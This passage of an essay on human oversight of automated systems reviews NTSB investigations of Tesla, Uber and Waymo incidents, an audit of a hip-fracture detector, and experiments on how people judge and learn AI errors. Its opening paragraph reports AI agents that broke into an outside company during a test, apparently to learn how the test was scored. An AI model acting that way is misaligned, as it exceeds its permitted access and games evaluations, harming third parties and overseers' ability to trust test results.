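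Motives inferred from human behaviour can be wrong for other kinds of AI system too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 on AI agents that had broken into an outside company during a test. According to METR, the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test was scored. Few people would suspect a human intruder of that motive.

Waymo updated the software in more than 3,000 vehicles by 17 November 2025, but the school bus violations continued. NTSB is investigating one from 12 January 2026, and its preliminary findings are in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no,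 and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

The software sent its question after other vehicles had passed the bus, The Star reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Five human drivers passed the bus as well as the Waymo, although the law required everyone to wait, so what a human driver would have done is less clear here than in Williston or Tempe. Those drivers passed on their own judgement, whereas the Waymo had stopped correctly and moved only after a human check made the outcome worse by giving it wrong information.

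On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had fixed the fault, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo finished installing it (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March 2026. A repair based on the cause of the first violations may not prevent the same mistake from happening in other ways.

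In another case, Waymo's software may have done better than a human driver would have. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, as Blad reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). The figure for the human driver comes from Waymo's own peer-reviewed model and depends on where the comparison starts. A driver who had noticed the other children, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars might have been going more slowly before the girl appeared. NHTSA is examining how Waymo designed its cars to behave near schools at the start and end of the school day.

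### Rates, and errors that operators catch

These investigations show how a failure happened, but not how often it happens. Waymo had received at least two dozen school-bus violations in Austin by late January 2026. The company compared this with more than 10,000 a year by human drivers, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so these counts mean little without the number of times each group met a stopped bus.

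Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have in the same cities, and NPR notes that two independent analyses support the company's claim that its cars are safer. A car with that record could still be worse than people at one task, such as waiting for a stopped school bus. For someone deciding what to check, the failure rate on that task matters more than the overall accident rate.

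Uber's crash records are also hard to interpret. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while the software was driving, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The software may have braked when other drivers did not expect it, or rear-end collisions may simply be common. To tell which, an investigator would need to know how far the test cars drove and how often human drivers are hit from behind on similar roads.

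Accident reports also leave out errors that operators catch. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks while the software was driving. When the software misjudged one and the operator braked in time, there was no accident to investigate. Someone who reads only accident reports will therefore see the failures of human oversight but few of its successes. The Austin violations are unusual because cameras on the buses recorded them even though nobody was hurt.

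### Auditing a hip-fracture detector

Researchers can avoid some of these gaps by examining a system's errors before anyone relies on it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2022) did this in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system for the detection of proximal femoral fractures*, which tested a system that looks for broken hips on X-rays. The system distinguished broken hips from intact ones better than the radiologists in the study, and still performed well on images from elsewhere. Good overall results can hide errors that a radiologist would not make, so the researchers then looked for these.

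The audit found that the system made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, which enlarges and deforms bone. A radiologist knows the disease and can look for a fracture separately. A classifier that has seen few such bones in training may be unable to tell the deformity from a fracture, but the audit did not identify the cause of the errors.

The audit also found that the system still tended to score broken hips higher than intact ones on the outside images, but the original threshold for reporting a fracture produced a different balance of missed fractures and false alarms. A hospital that installed the system with that threshold could get much worse results than the published accuracy, even with no fault in the software.

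Operators can act on both findings before a patient is harmed. The hospital should test the threshold on its own images, and doctors should take particular care when reading X-rays of patients with known bone disease. An audit can also count errors among all the cases tested, which no crash investigation can do. But an audit covers only the cases the researchers collected, and tests the software without the doctors who would use it.

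### Whether blaming operators hides bad design

Attributing a failure to the operator's misunderstanding can be convenient for the company that built the system. After NTSB released its preliminary findings on the Austin case, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The remote agent did give a wrong answer, but NTSB had not determined a probable cause. Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months, and the company had already traced earlier cases to its own design. The headline would lead readers to think about the agent's training rather than why one wrong answer was enough to send a car past children boarding a bus.

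The Williston crash gives the objection more support. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering function on roads with ramps, but the car's software classed the crash highway as a "preferred" road and would have let the driver set a speed of up to 90 mph there. The car itself could therefore mislead a driver about where to use the function. It also judged attention by force on the steering wheel, which NTSB called a poor substitute because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. NTSB included the design in its statement of probable cause because the design had allowed the driver to stop paying attention for long periods.

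About five months before the Tempe crash, Uber cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. Telling operators to concentrate harder would not have changed the staffing or the lack of review.

Operators' understanding matters, even though a lack of it is seldom a sufficient explanation for an accident and a company should not rely on warnings where it could change the design. Investigators identified the design faults in these cases by asking what the system could detect and what it did with the information. Drivers also have to use the system they have until someone improves it, and in 2016 a Tesla driver who knew that the system might not respond to crossing traffic had a better chance of avoiding a crash than one who did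 not. A fair test is whether a trained, attentive person would have had enough time and information to prevent the harm. In Williston and Tempe such a person probably would have, but both companies had made it likely that the driver would be inattentive.

### The recommendations and what came of them

After Williston, the NTSB directed its main recommendations at manufacturers and regulators rather than drivers. It asked six manufacturers, including Tesla, to prevent their driver-assistance systems from working outside the conditions they were designed for, and to find a better way to detect whether the driver is paying attention. It said the government should define what data an automated car has to record, and require manufacturers to report crashes together with the distance driven under automated control. Those distances would make it possible to calculate crash rates, which individual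 investigations cannot provide.

The investigators made the recommendation on recorded data because they had to rely on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the evidence about its own product. The car had saved 53 kinds of measurement, but no commercially available tool could read them.

Tesla had already made some changes by the time the report appeared. From September 2016, a driver on a preferred road at more than 45 mph got a first warning after two or three minutes without hands on the wheel. The earlier software had allowed up to five minutes. If the car alerted a driver three separate times, automatic steering switched off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. A European rule then in preparation called for a warning after only 15 seconds and a shutdown after a minute. Drivers could still turn on Autopilot wherever the lane markings were clear enough.

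By November 2019, most of the manufacturers had told the NTSB that they were improving driver monitoring or planned to. The NTSB rated the overall response as acceptable but left the recommendation open. In 2020, after another Tesla crash, in Mountain View, California, the NTSB asked federal agencies to set a performance standard for driver monitoring systems and to make these systems compulsory.

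Uber made the most thorough changes, most of them before NTSB published its report. Besides correcting the path prediction and removing the braking delay, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second operator back in each car, and installed a camera system that chimes when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. When it resumed testing, it limited its cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. NTSB's remaining recommendation to the company was to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

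NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists closing dates for only three of the recommendations from the two crashes. One is the request to Uber, which NTSB closed in 2024 after another developer bought Uber's self-driving division. The other two went to an association of state vehicle authorities and, apparently, to two manufacturers' trade associations, which NTSB had asked to pass on its advice. A closing date does not show whether NTSB was satisfied with the response. The list gives no closing date for the recommendations on recording data or monitoring drivers. In August 2026 it still stated that the United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring and no requirement to record how an automated driving system was operating, so investigators of the next crash may again have to ask the manufacturer what its car was doing.

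## Experiments on what people expect of AI and what training changes

Investigators of the Williston crash could not establish whether the driver knew what his car was unable to detect. Experimenters can ask participants what they know about a system's limits, choose which errors each participant sees, and teach one group something that another group isn't taught. This lets them find out where people's expectations of AI come from and whether practice or teaching improves them.

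### Predicting AI results from human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested human projection with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They paid people to answer the questions and measured each question's difficulty by the share who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the same questions correctly, compared with 67% for the people, and its errors were unrelated to the questions' difficulty for people.

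Other participants then predicted the results, 222 of them for a randomly chosen person and 911 for ChatGPT. For each additional point of difficulty, participants lowered the expected chance of success by 0.65 percentage points for a person and by 0.32 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success did not depend on difficulty.

Next, the participants learned whether the same test taker had solved a different question, and revised their predictions. A failure lowered their expectations more if the question was easy, and a success raised them more if it was hard. This is sound reasoning about people. Suppose a strong student solves 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 70% and 20%. The weak student is 15 times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy question (30% against 2%), but only twice as likely to fail a hard one (80% against 40%), so failing an easy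 question is much stronger evidence of weakness. The same reasoning is wrong for a system that is equally likely to fail on both kinds of question.

ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and human projection may suit some newer models better. In Park and colleagues' tests on Korean exam questions, the corresponding figures for GPT-5.1 were 0.74 with little or no reasoning and 0.14 with reasoning. The 0.32 that people expected lies between them. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the same expectation can be too steep for one setting of a model and too shallow for another.

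### All-or-nothing adoption

Dreyfuss and Raux built a task in which an AI did better than people on hard questions but worse on easy ones. The AI solved 66% of both kinds, while people solved 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones. Someone who thinks of ability as a single quantity would wrongly conclude from the AI's lead on hard questions that it must also lead on easy ones. Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI. A colour showed them whether each question was easy or hard, and they saw whether each choice had succeeded. At the end, they chose a person or the AI for ten more questions of each kind.

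Giving the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI works best, with an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20. Using only the AI yields 13.2, and using only people yields 10.1.

One group saw an AI that had a name, seemed to type out its answers and was described in the instructions as an active agent. The other group saw a neutral "black box". In the first group, 34% of the 59 participants over-adopted the AI by using it for everything, compared with 15% of the 58 in the second. Only 55% of the first group found the best plan, compared with 73% of the second. The groups were small, so the difference in over-adoption was about 11 people, and Dreyfuss and Raux had chosen the success rates to make over-adoption likely. But the black-box group had no extra information about the AI's errors, so a less human appearance was enough to change how people interpreted the same evidence.

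### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

Projection can also make people give up on a useful system. Dewey is a chatbot on the website ParentData.org that answers questions about pregnancy and young children. People who rated its answers found most of them very useful, but it sometimes misunderstands a question. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same thing in different words and got a useless answer both times. Parents rated one misunderstanding in each pair as more reasonable than the other. In the researchers' hypothetical example, someone asks which brand of car seat to buy. A reply about where to install the seat would be as useless as one about brands of baby food, but a person might conceivably give the first.

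About 900 parents and expectant parents then read either the reasonable or the unreasonable errors. The unreasonable errors lowered readers' estimates of the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 49% of those who had seen reasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Only about 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and about six (1.3%) in the second went on to use the chatbot, Dewey.

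Dewey is accurate despite its odd errors, so Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as a mistake. But a parent who knew nothing else about Dewey had some reason for caution. We cannot tell from one chatbot whether systems that make bizarre errors are generally worse than systems that make understandable ones.

### Generalising from a single answer

Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question to its performance on another. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two sets of tests for language models, MMLU, which covers 57 academic and practical subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which contains puzzles meant to be difficult for models.

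For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds at all. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that this is because people see ability in mathematics as related to ability in physics, but not to ability in literature. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to pick out pairs that were likely to change people's minds. As a result, their final collection of 18,972 judgements contains far more changes of mind than ordinary experience would produce.

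The researchers used these judgements to predict which questions people would give to various models, then calculated how often those models would be right. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but the largest did worse when mistakes were serious, because a few good answers made people too confident about the rest. GPT-4 was among the models that could do worse. The participants never gave the models any tasks, so this reversal was calculated from their stated beliefs rather than observed.

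### When easy errors did not matter more

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more than errors on hard ones. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

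Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what using the tool is worth to them, so the bids measure in money how much they rely on it.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who had seen errors on complex ones bid 25, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of five cents.

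The bids were also low. A participant who cared only about average earnings would bid 45 cents if they expected a 90% chance of success, and 25 cents if they expected 50%. Participants may have bid low because they had to write the descriptions for the new diagrams themselves and doubted they would do it well, or because they disliked the risk of paying for nothing.

Anthis and colleagues distinguish alignment from clarity to explain why easy errors did not matter more. Alignment is how well a tool's pattern of success and failure matches what the user already expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. A pocket calculator's abilities are unlike a person's, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it does. Users can learn an aligned pattern from a few examples, but they need more experience to learn a misaligned one unless it is easy to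 spot.

The diagram tool's errors on simple tasks didn't match what people expect, but their pattern was easy to see. The tasks ran roughly from easy to hard or from hard to easy, so the errors clustered at one end, and participants saw a summary afterwards. In the prediction experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux and by Vafa and colleagues, people saw a single result before revising an estimate, and had to infer the rest from what they knew about people. Dewey's misunderstandings had no visible pattern either.

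The adoption experiment can still fit this account, even though its participants made 60 choices and many gave everything to the AI, because the difference they had to notice on easy questions was small. Someone who divided the 30 easy questions equally would see people solve about 12 of 15 and the AI about 10 of 15, and chance can easily reverse such a gap.

The results are compatible if people judge a system by what humans find difficult mainly when they cannot see the system's own pattern of errors. Anthis and colleagues arrived at this explanation after seeing their data, and their experiment did not vary how clear the pattern was. They suggest a follow-up in which the errors depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels.

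Easy errors made participants less optimistic about how much AI would help them, even though the bids hardly differed, so the studies may disagree partly because one measured beliefs and the other measured spending. People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. People who follow the subject may already have heard that AI fails at simple things. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it raises the possibility that human projection will weaken as such knowledge spreads.

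### Learning by use

Operators might learn what errors a system makes just by working with it. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, using 16 rounds of 12 trivia questions. After each round, participants estimated how many questions they had got right and how many another person or an AI system had got right.

Without feedback, participants thought that another person would beat them by 0.8 questions per round and that the AI would beat them by 3.0. They also expected the AI's skill to vary less from topic to topic. Other participants saw the true scores after every round. They corrected their estimates quickly over the first four to six rounds and slowly after that, but at the end they still rated accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people. Because the researchers had matched the AI systems to the human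 players, part of the high opinion of AI came from the label "AI", and it remained after 15 rounds of feedback. The experiment took place in January 2023, and current models would deserve higher estimates than the models of that time.

A score after each round shows how often a system errs, but an operator who wants to know which cases to check needs feedback on single cases. Bansal and colleagues report that people learn over many interactions where they can trust a system, and that this can greatly improve the decisions they make with it. According to *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), the main result of the 2019 experiments in *Beyond Accuracy* was that people worked best with systems whose errors were simple to describe and occurred consistently. This supports the two properties that Bansal and colleagues had proposed,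 parsimony and low stochasticity.

People may also benefit from a system without learning where it errs, if they can recognise its errors when they see them. In Stall Catchers, an online game for Alzheimer's research, volunteers watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had players complete 150 trials, first alone and then with recommendations from a simulated AI assistant. The assistant had three versions, which were equally accurate but had different balances of missed stalls and false alarms.

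Novices became more accurate, though not as accurate as the assistant, and the best players could generally tell when to follow it. Results were most mixed for players whose accuracy was close to the assistant's, some of whom improved while others got worse. The balance between the assistant's false alarms and missed stalls also mattered. Players were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they could easily reject false alarms from a version that rarely missed a stall, as they could see in the video that the blood was moving.

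In that version, the assistant made its errors where the players were skilled, so they could catch each one as it came up without knowing the pattern. This works only if the operator looks at every case. An operator who has time to check only one case in ten has to know beforehand which one to choose.

### Teaching StarCraft players about planted failures

Druce and colleagues tested whether explanations could teach a pattern that people would not learn by playing. Their participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with the strategy game StarCraft 2. They defended a base against waves of enemies and could decide when to let an AI helper take part.

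The researchers had sabotaged the helper so that it did badly in about a third of the waves. Under certain conditions, it stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. For example, it did this when an enemy stood in the bottom left quarter of the map while the player had an odd number of soldiers.

Nobody would guess that rule from experience with people. Participants looked for human reasons, saying that the helper "gets overwhelmed" or "is scared of the big enemies". Some dismissed it as terrible after a few failures, though it was useful in most waves. Druce and colleagues found no evidence that participants' understanding or scores improved significantly before they received explanations.

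The explanations came with replays of earlier games. For each of the helper's actions, participants could see which features of the situation had led to it, such as the number of enemies in one half of the map. An experimenter guided them through clear examples of good and bad behaviour and had them read explanations aloud and say what they meant. Their understanding and scores then improved. They got better at choosing when to use the helper, and some worked around its faults by positioning their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter, so that the helper would not fail.

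The main weakness of this evidence is that the same people played before and after the explanations, so practice may account for part of the gain. The planted rules were also exact and short enough to state in one sentence each, whereas errors in a head-scan tool seldom follow such neat rules. Even under these favourable conditions, some participants understood correct explanations but rejected them because no person would fail in that way.

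### Examples and rules

Guided sessions like these take a lot of time. Mozannar and colleagues looked for training that a computer could largely prepare by itself. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), they assumed that people decide whether to rely on an AI by recalling similar past cases, and used a model of this process to select the most instructive examples. Participants tried to decide each example with the AI's help and then received feedback. The training was designed to help them find the region where the AI made its errors. About half of the trained participants correctly identified it, and their performance improved.

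Rules might be easier to remember than examples. For *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds groups of cases where either the person or the AI tends to do better. A language model then describes each group in words, and the algorithm refines the description by comparing it with similar cases outside the group. People were given rules such as relying on their own judgment when looking for traffic lights in street photographs, but using the AI's help when a picture was blurry.

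On the traffic-light task, people and the AI were each right about 79% of the time alone. People who had the AI's help but no training were right 77.2% of the time. Training in the rules improved their accuracy. On MMLU questions, people with help from GPT-3.5 were right about 75% of the time, with or without training. GPT-3.5 was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people on these questions, and Mozannar and colleagues think this gap is one reason the rules made no difference.

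Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons. They first checked whether the models' errors followed patterns that could be taught. They counted a group of questions as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of them wrong. Among MMLU's health questions, two subjects met this standard for GPT-3.5 and contained 36.7% of its errors. In a collection of school mathematics problems, one skill met it for GPT-4o and contained 11.2% of its errors. So there were patterns to teach, but someone who learned the one for GPT-4o would still be unprepared for almost nine in ten of its errors. Both models are now out of date, and as a model improves, its remaining errors may be harder to summarise.

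Next, they examined the descriptions, which were scored from 1 to 5 on how well they matched a known pattern. The 2023 algorithm's descriptions never averaged more than 3.25. Giving a language model the wrongly answered questions and asking what they had in common produced scores close to 4. Descriptions that score 3 often leave out something essential, so the participants in 2023 may have learned rules that were too vague to use.

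Stringham and colleagues reused Mozannar and colleagues' descriptions but measured success differently, asking 20 participants only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the training, 18 of them were better at anticipating the AI's failures. A person can know that an answer is doubtful and still be unable to find a better one, so the 2023 training may have worked without raising the number of correct answers.

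This study was small and had no untrained comparison group. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, and they saw the same questions before and after the training. The training also did some harm. Participants' accuracy at anticipating failures fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. They seem to have applied descriptions to questions that those descriptions did not fit. Each figure rests on very few questions, but together they suggest that recognising which cases a rule covers is a separate skill that operators need.

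### Descriptions shown with the case

Cabrera and colleagues removed the need for that skill by having the computer show each description next to the cases it applied to. They gave each of 225 people one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some had AI suggestions, and some had suggestions with these descriptions, which were short warnings such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

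The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its errors exactly. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another. For hotel reviews, the weak groups were short reviews and reviews with many exclamation marks. For birds, they were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker.

People with suggestions and warnings were more accurate than people without AI on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images, where people working alone were right about 90% of the time. Adding warnings to the suggestions did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

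The warnings helped most clearly when people were identifying woodpeckers. People working alone could tell the two kinds apart, but those who saw the AI's suggestion without a warning often accepted it when it was wrong. With the warning, people looked for themselves and got it right.

On the hotel reviews, by contrast, the warnings did not make people significantly more accurate in either weak group. This is surprising because each review was either truthful or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Reversing the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared, and accepting it otherwise, would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right. The AI alone got 22, and participants on average did worse than that. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know what to do with a warning when they could not judge the review themselves. Adding an instruction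 to choose the other answer might have helped more.

Warnings also had an effect the researchers had not predicted. People seemed to rely more on the AI in cases without a warning, where it was nearly always right, but their ratings of how much they trusted it did not change. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also defines overreliance as something people do, separate from the trust they feel. A questionnaire about trust would not have detected this benefit of the warnings, and could also fail to detect a harm.

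### When more knowledge did not help

Knowing how a system works can make people feel capable without making them more careful. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a job application letter using one. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the tool. The others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, including how a language model produces suggestions and how the software filters them. The researchers put a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions.

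A short test confirmed that the second group understood the tool better, and they also found it easier to use. But they accepted more faulty suggestions for each word they wrote, and their finished letters contained more errors. The two groups did not differ in how often they asked for suggestions or how much they edited them. Two researchers who rated the letters found no difference in relevance, flow or tone.

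Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the tool led people to trust it too much, but there may be other explanations. The second group had fewer native English speakers (42% against 67%), though a statistical check did not show that this affected the results. In an earlier trial with eight people, those who learned how the tool worked accepted a smaller share of faulty suggestions. The main result is more reliable than that trial because each group had 24 people, but it still needs repeating.

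Knowing how the tool worked was also unlikely to help in this experiment. The mistakes came from a language model that was separately instructed to damage two suggestions picked at random, so nothing in the video could have helped anyone predict which ones. In the Williston crash, by contrast, the failure followed from the design, so a driver who knew the design could have predicted it.

**Explanations of single answers** have a poor record too. In a 2021 experiment that Stringham and colleagues cite, Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations can lead people to trust an AI's predictions when they should not. If people find explanations of both right and wrong answers convincing, they accept more of each. Suppose a system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and explanations raise the share that people accept from 75% to 90% in both groups. People then accept 12 more right answers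 and three more wrong ones. This is a net loss if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people were worse at noticing a model's large mistakes when the model was simple enough for them to see how it reached a prediction. Cabrera and colleagues attribute this to information overload, because people who are following a calculation have less attention left for asking whether its answer makes sense. Professional training does not necessarily protect people either. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not help clinicians who were working with a biased model.

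### Which knowledge helped

The teaching experiments differ in what participants learned and in whether they had to recognise the relevant cases themselves.

| Experiment | What participants learned | Who recognised the relevant cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Druce and colleagues | What led the helper to act well or badly | The player | Better understanding and higher scores |
| *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* | When to rely on the AI | The participant | More accurate on photographs, no change on MMLU |
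| Stringham and colleagues | The AI's strengths and weaknesses by type of question | The participant | Better at anticipating failures, but worse on some subjects |
| Cabrera and colleagues | The AI's accuracy on weak groups | The computer | More accurate than people without AI on two of three tasks |
| Rismani and colleagues | How the tool produces suggestions | Not applicable, as the errors were random | More errors in the finished letters |

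The teaching that helped usually described visible conditions under which the system fails, such as an odd number of soldiers, a blurry photograph or a woodpecker. People can notice these before they know whether the AI is right. An explanation of a single answer gives reasons for accepting that answer but doesn't identify such conditions, and the operator still has to judge whether the reasons are good.

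Knowing how a system works can still be useful. The StarCraft explanations told players which features of the situation caused an action, and they helped because players could turn them into a prediction and act on it in the next wave. The video about the writing tool described a mechanism but gave no way to predict the errors. An operator can therefore judge an explanation by whether it changes which cases they would check.

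Knowing when the AI was likely to fail was not enough when people had no better answer themselves. The warning about woodpeckers worked because participants could tell the birds apart, but many who read a warning about a hotel review could only guess. GPT-3.5's users had the same difficulty with MMLU questions. An operator in that position needs someone to refer the case to or a second source to consult, and participants in these experiments were given neither.

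These experiments used different tasks, people and systems, so something other than the kind of knowledge could explain the results. The writing experiment came closest to a direct comparison, but neither of its groups learned where the errors would be. Participants in these experiments also used what they had learned almost at once, whereas an operator may have to remember a failure condition for months before it applies. A more decisive experiment would use a system whose errors follow from its design. It would teach one group the failure conditions, another the design and a third both, and test all three again several weeks later.

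## Signs that an AI decision needs checking

An operator who never learned or has forgotten where a system fails can still look for warning signs. These are observations that suggest an error is more likely than usual, such as an unusual input or an answer that changes when someone asks again. No sign proves that an output is wrong, so operators need to know how often each sign correctly indicates an error and how it can mislead them.

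### How many flags are real errors

A sign's sensitivity is the share of a system's errors that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. The meaning of a flag also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of all outputs that are wrong. If these are *s*, *f* and *b*, the share of flags that are real errors is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose a sign flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. Over 1,000 outputs, it would produce these results for a system that is wrong 20% of the time and one that is wrong 2% of the time.

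| | 20% error rate | 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 160 of 200 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 67% | 14% |

The sign is equally good in both columns, but the better system produces fewer errors and more correct outputs that can be flagged by mistake. An operator sees one false alarm for every two real errors with the worse system, but about six for every real error with the better one, and may start to ignore the sign. That could be a mistake, because a flagged output from the better system is still seven times as likely to be wrong as its average output. With the costs used earlier, a check is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 7.4%, so checking every flagged output remains worthwhile until the system's error rate falls to about 1%.

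Two signs together are usually stronger evidence of an error than one. A flag from this sign multiplies the odds of an error by *s* / *f*, which is 8. If a second sign were equally good and independent of the first, its flag would multiply the odds by 8 again, and at a 2% error rate about 57% of the outputs with both flags would be wrong. The gain is usually smaller because real signs overlap. For example, a hard question can cause both low confidence and changing answers.

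Researchers often use AUROC to measure how well a sign separates errors from correct outputs. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct output, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on how often the system makes errors, which makes it convenient for comparing signs. For the same reason, a sign with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms on a system that is rarely wrong.

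### Inputs unlike the training data

Training fits a system to its examples but doesn't directly limit what the system returns for an input unlike any of them. Head scans taken after surgery, bones deformed by Paget's disease and a truck crossing a Tesla's path were all cases of this kind or fell outside the conditions the designers had planned for. An operator can often spot such cases before the system produces an output.

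AI systems also make errors on ordinary inputs, so checking only the decisions they make on unfamiliar inputs will miss some errors. In Geneva, many of the software's errors involved thin bleeds, calcium deposits and normal blood vessels, which all occur in the kind of scan it was built for. Some checks on unfamiliar inputs may also be unnecessary, because some systems handle these inputs well, as the latest language models did with the games in ARC-AGI-3.

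It may be hard to tell which questions are unfamiliar to a language model, since its training text is usually secret and covers most subjects. One clue that a question is unfamiliar is that its subject is specialised. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), the small model Llama 3.2 3B answered 64.2% of trivia questions correctly but only 22.0% of medical ones. The medical questions may have been harder rather than less familiar, but an operator would have had good reason to check those answers either way.

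Operators sometimes know a relevant fact that the system lacks, but this matters only if the fact would have changed many outputs. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) told half of their 72 participants that a model for predicting people's incomes did not use marital status, the most informative item in the data. These participants relied on the model about as much as the others did. This was reasonable, because including marital status raised the model's accuracy only from 83% to 84%.

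### Stated confidence

A system's stated confidence helps show which decisions need checking only if it is lower when the answer is wrong. This property is called discrimination. It differs from calibration, which means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so that outputs given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore measures calibration and discrimination separately.

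Zhang and colleagues' income model had both properties. Some participants saw its confidence expressed as "correct *N* times out of 10". Dorsch and Moll noted that this improved participants' reliance on the model but not their final accuracy. Participants working alone were less accurate than the model at every level of the model's confidence, even the lowest, so they had no better answer to substitute for a doubtful prediction.

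A model's low confidence is a reason to look for more evidence, but it does not show that the operator's own answer is better. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimated each person's chance of being right on a case from the rules that person used on similar cases, and compared it with the model's chance. In an experiment with 293 people, participants relied on the model more appropriately when the design used this comparison than when it used only the model's confidence.

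The income model calculated its confidence as a probability, but when a chatbot writes "I am 90% sure", it generates the number as text. The probabilities inside a language model are fairly well calibrated after the first stage of training, but the later training that turns it into an assistant makes their calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after the later training. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by about 13 percentage points, and the chat format added almost three more.

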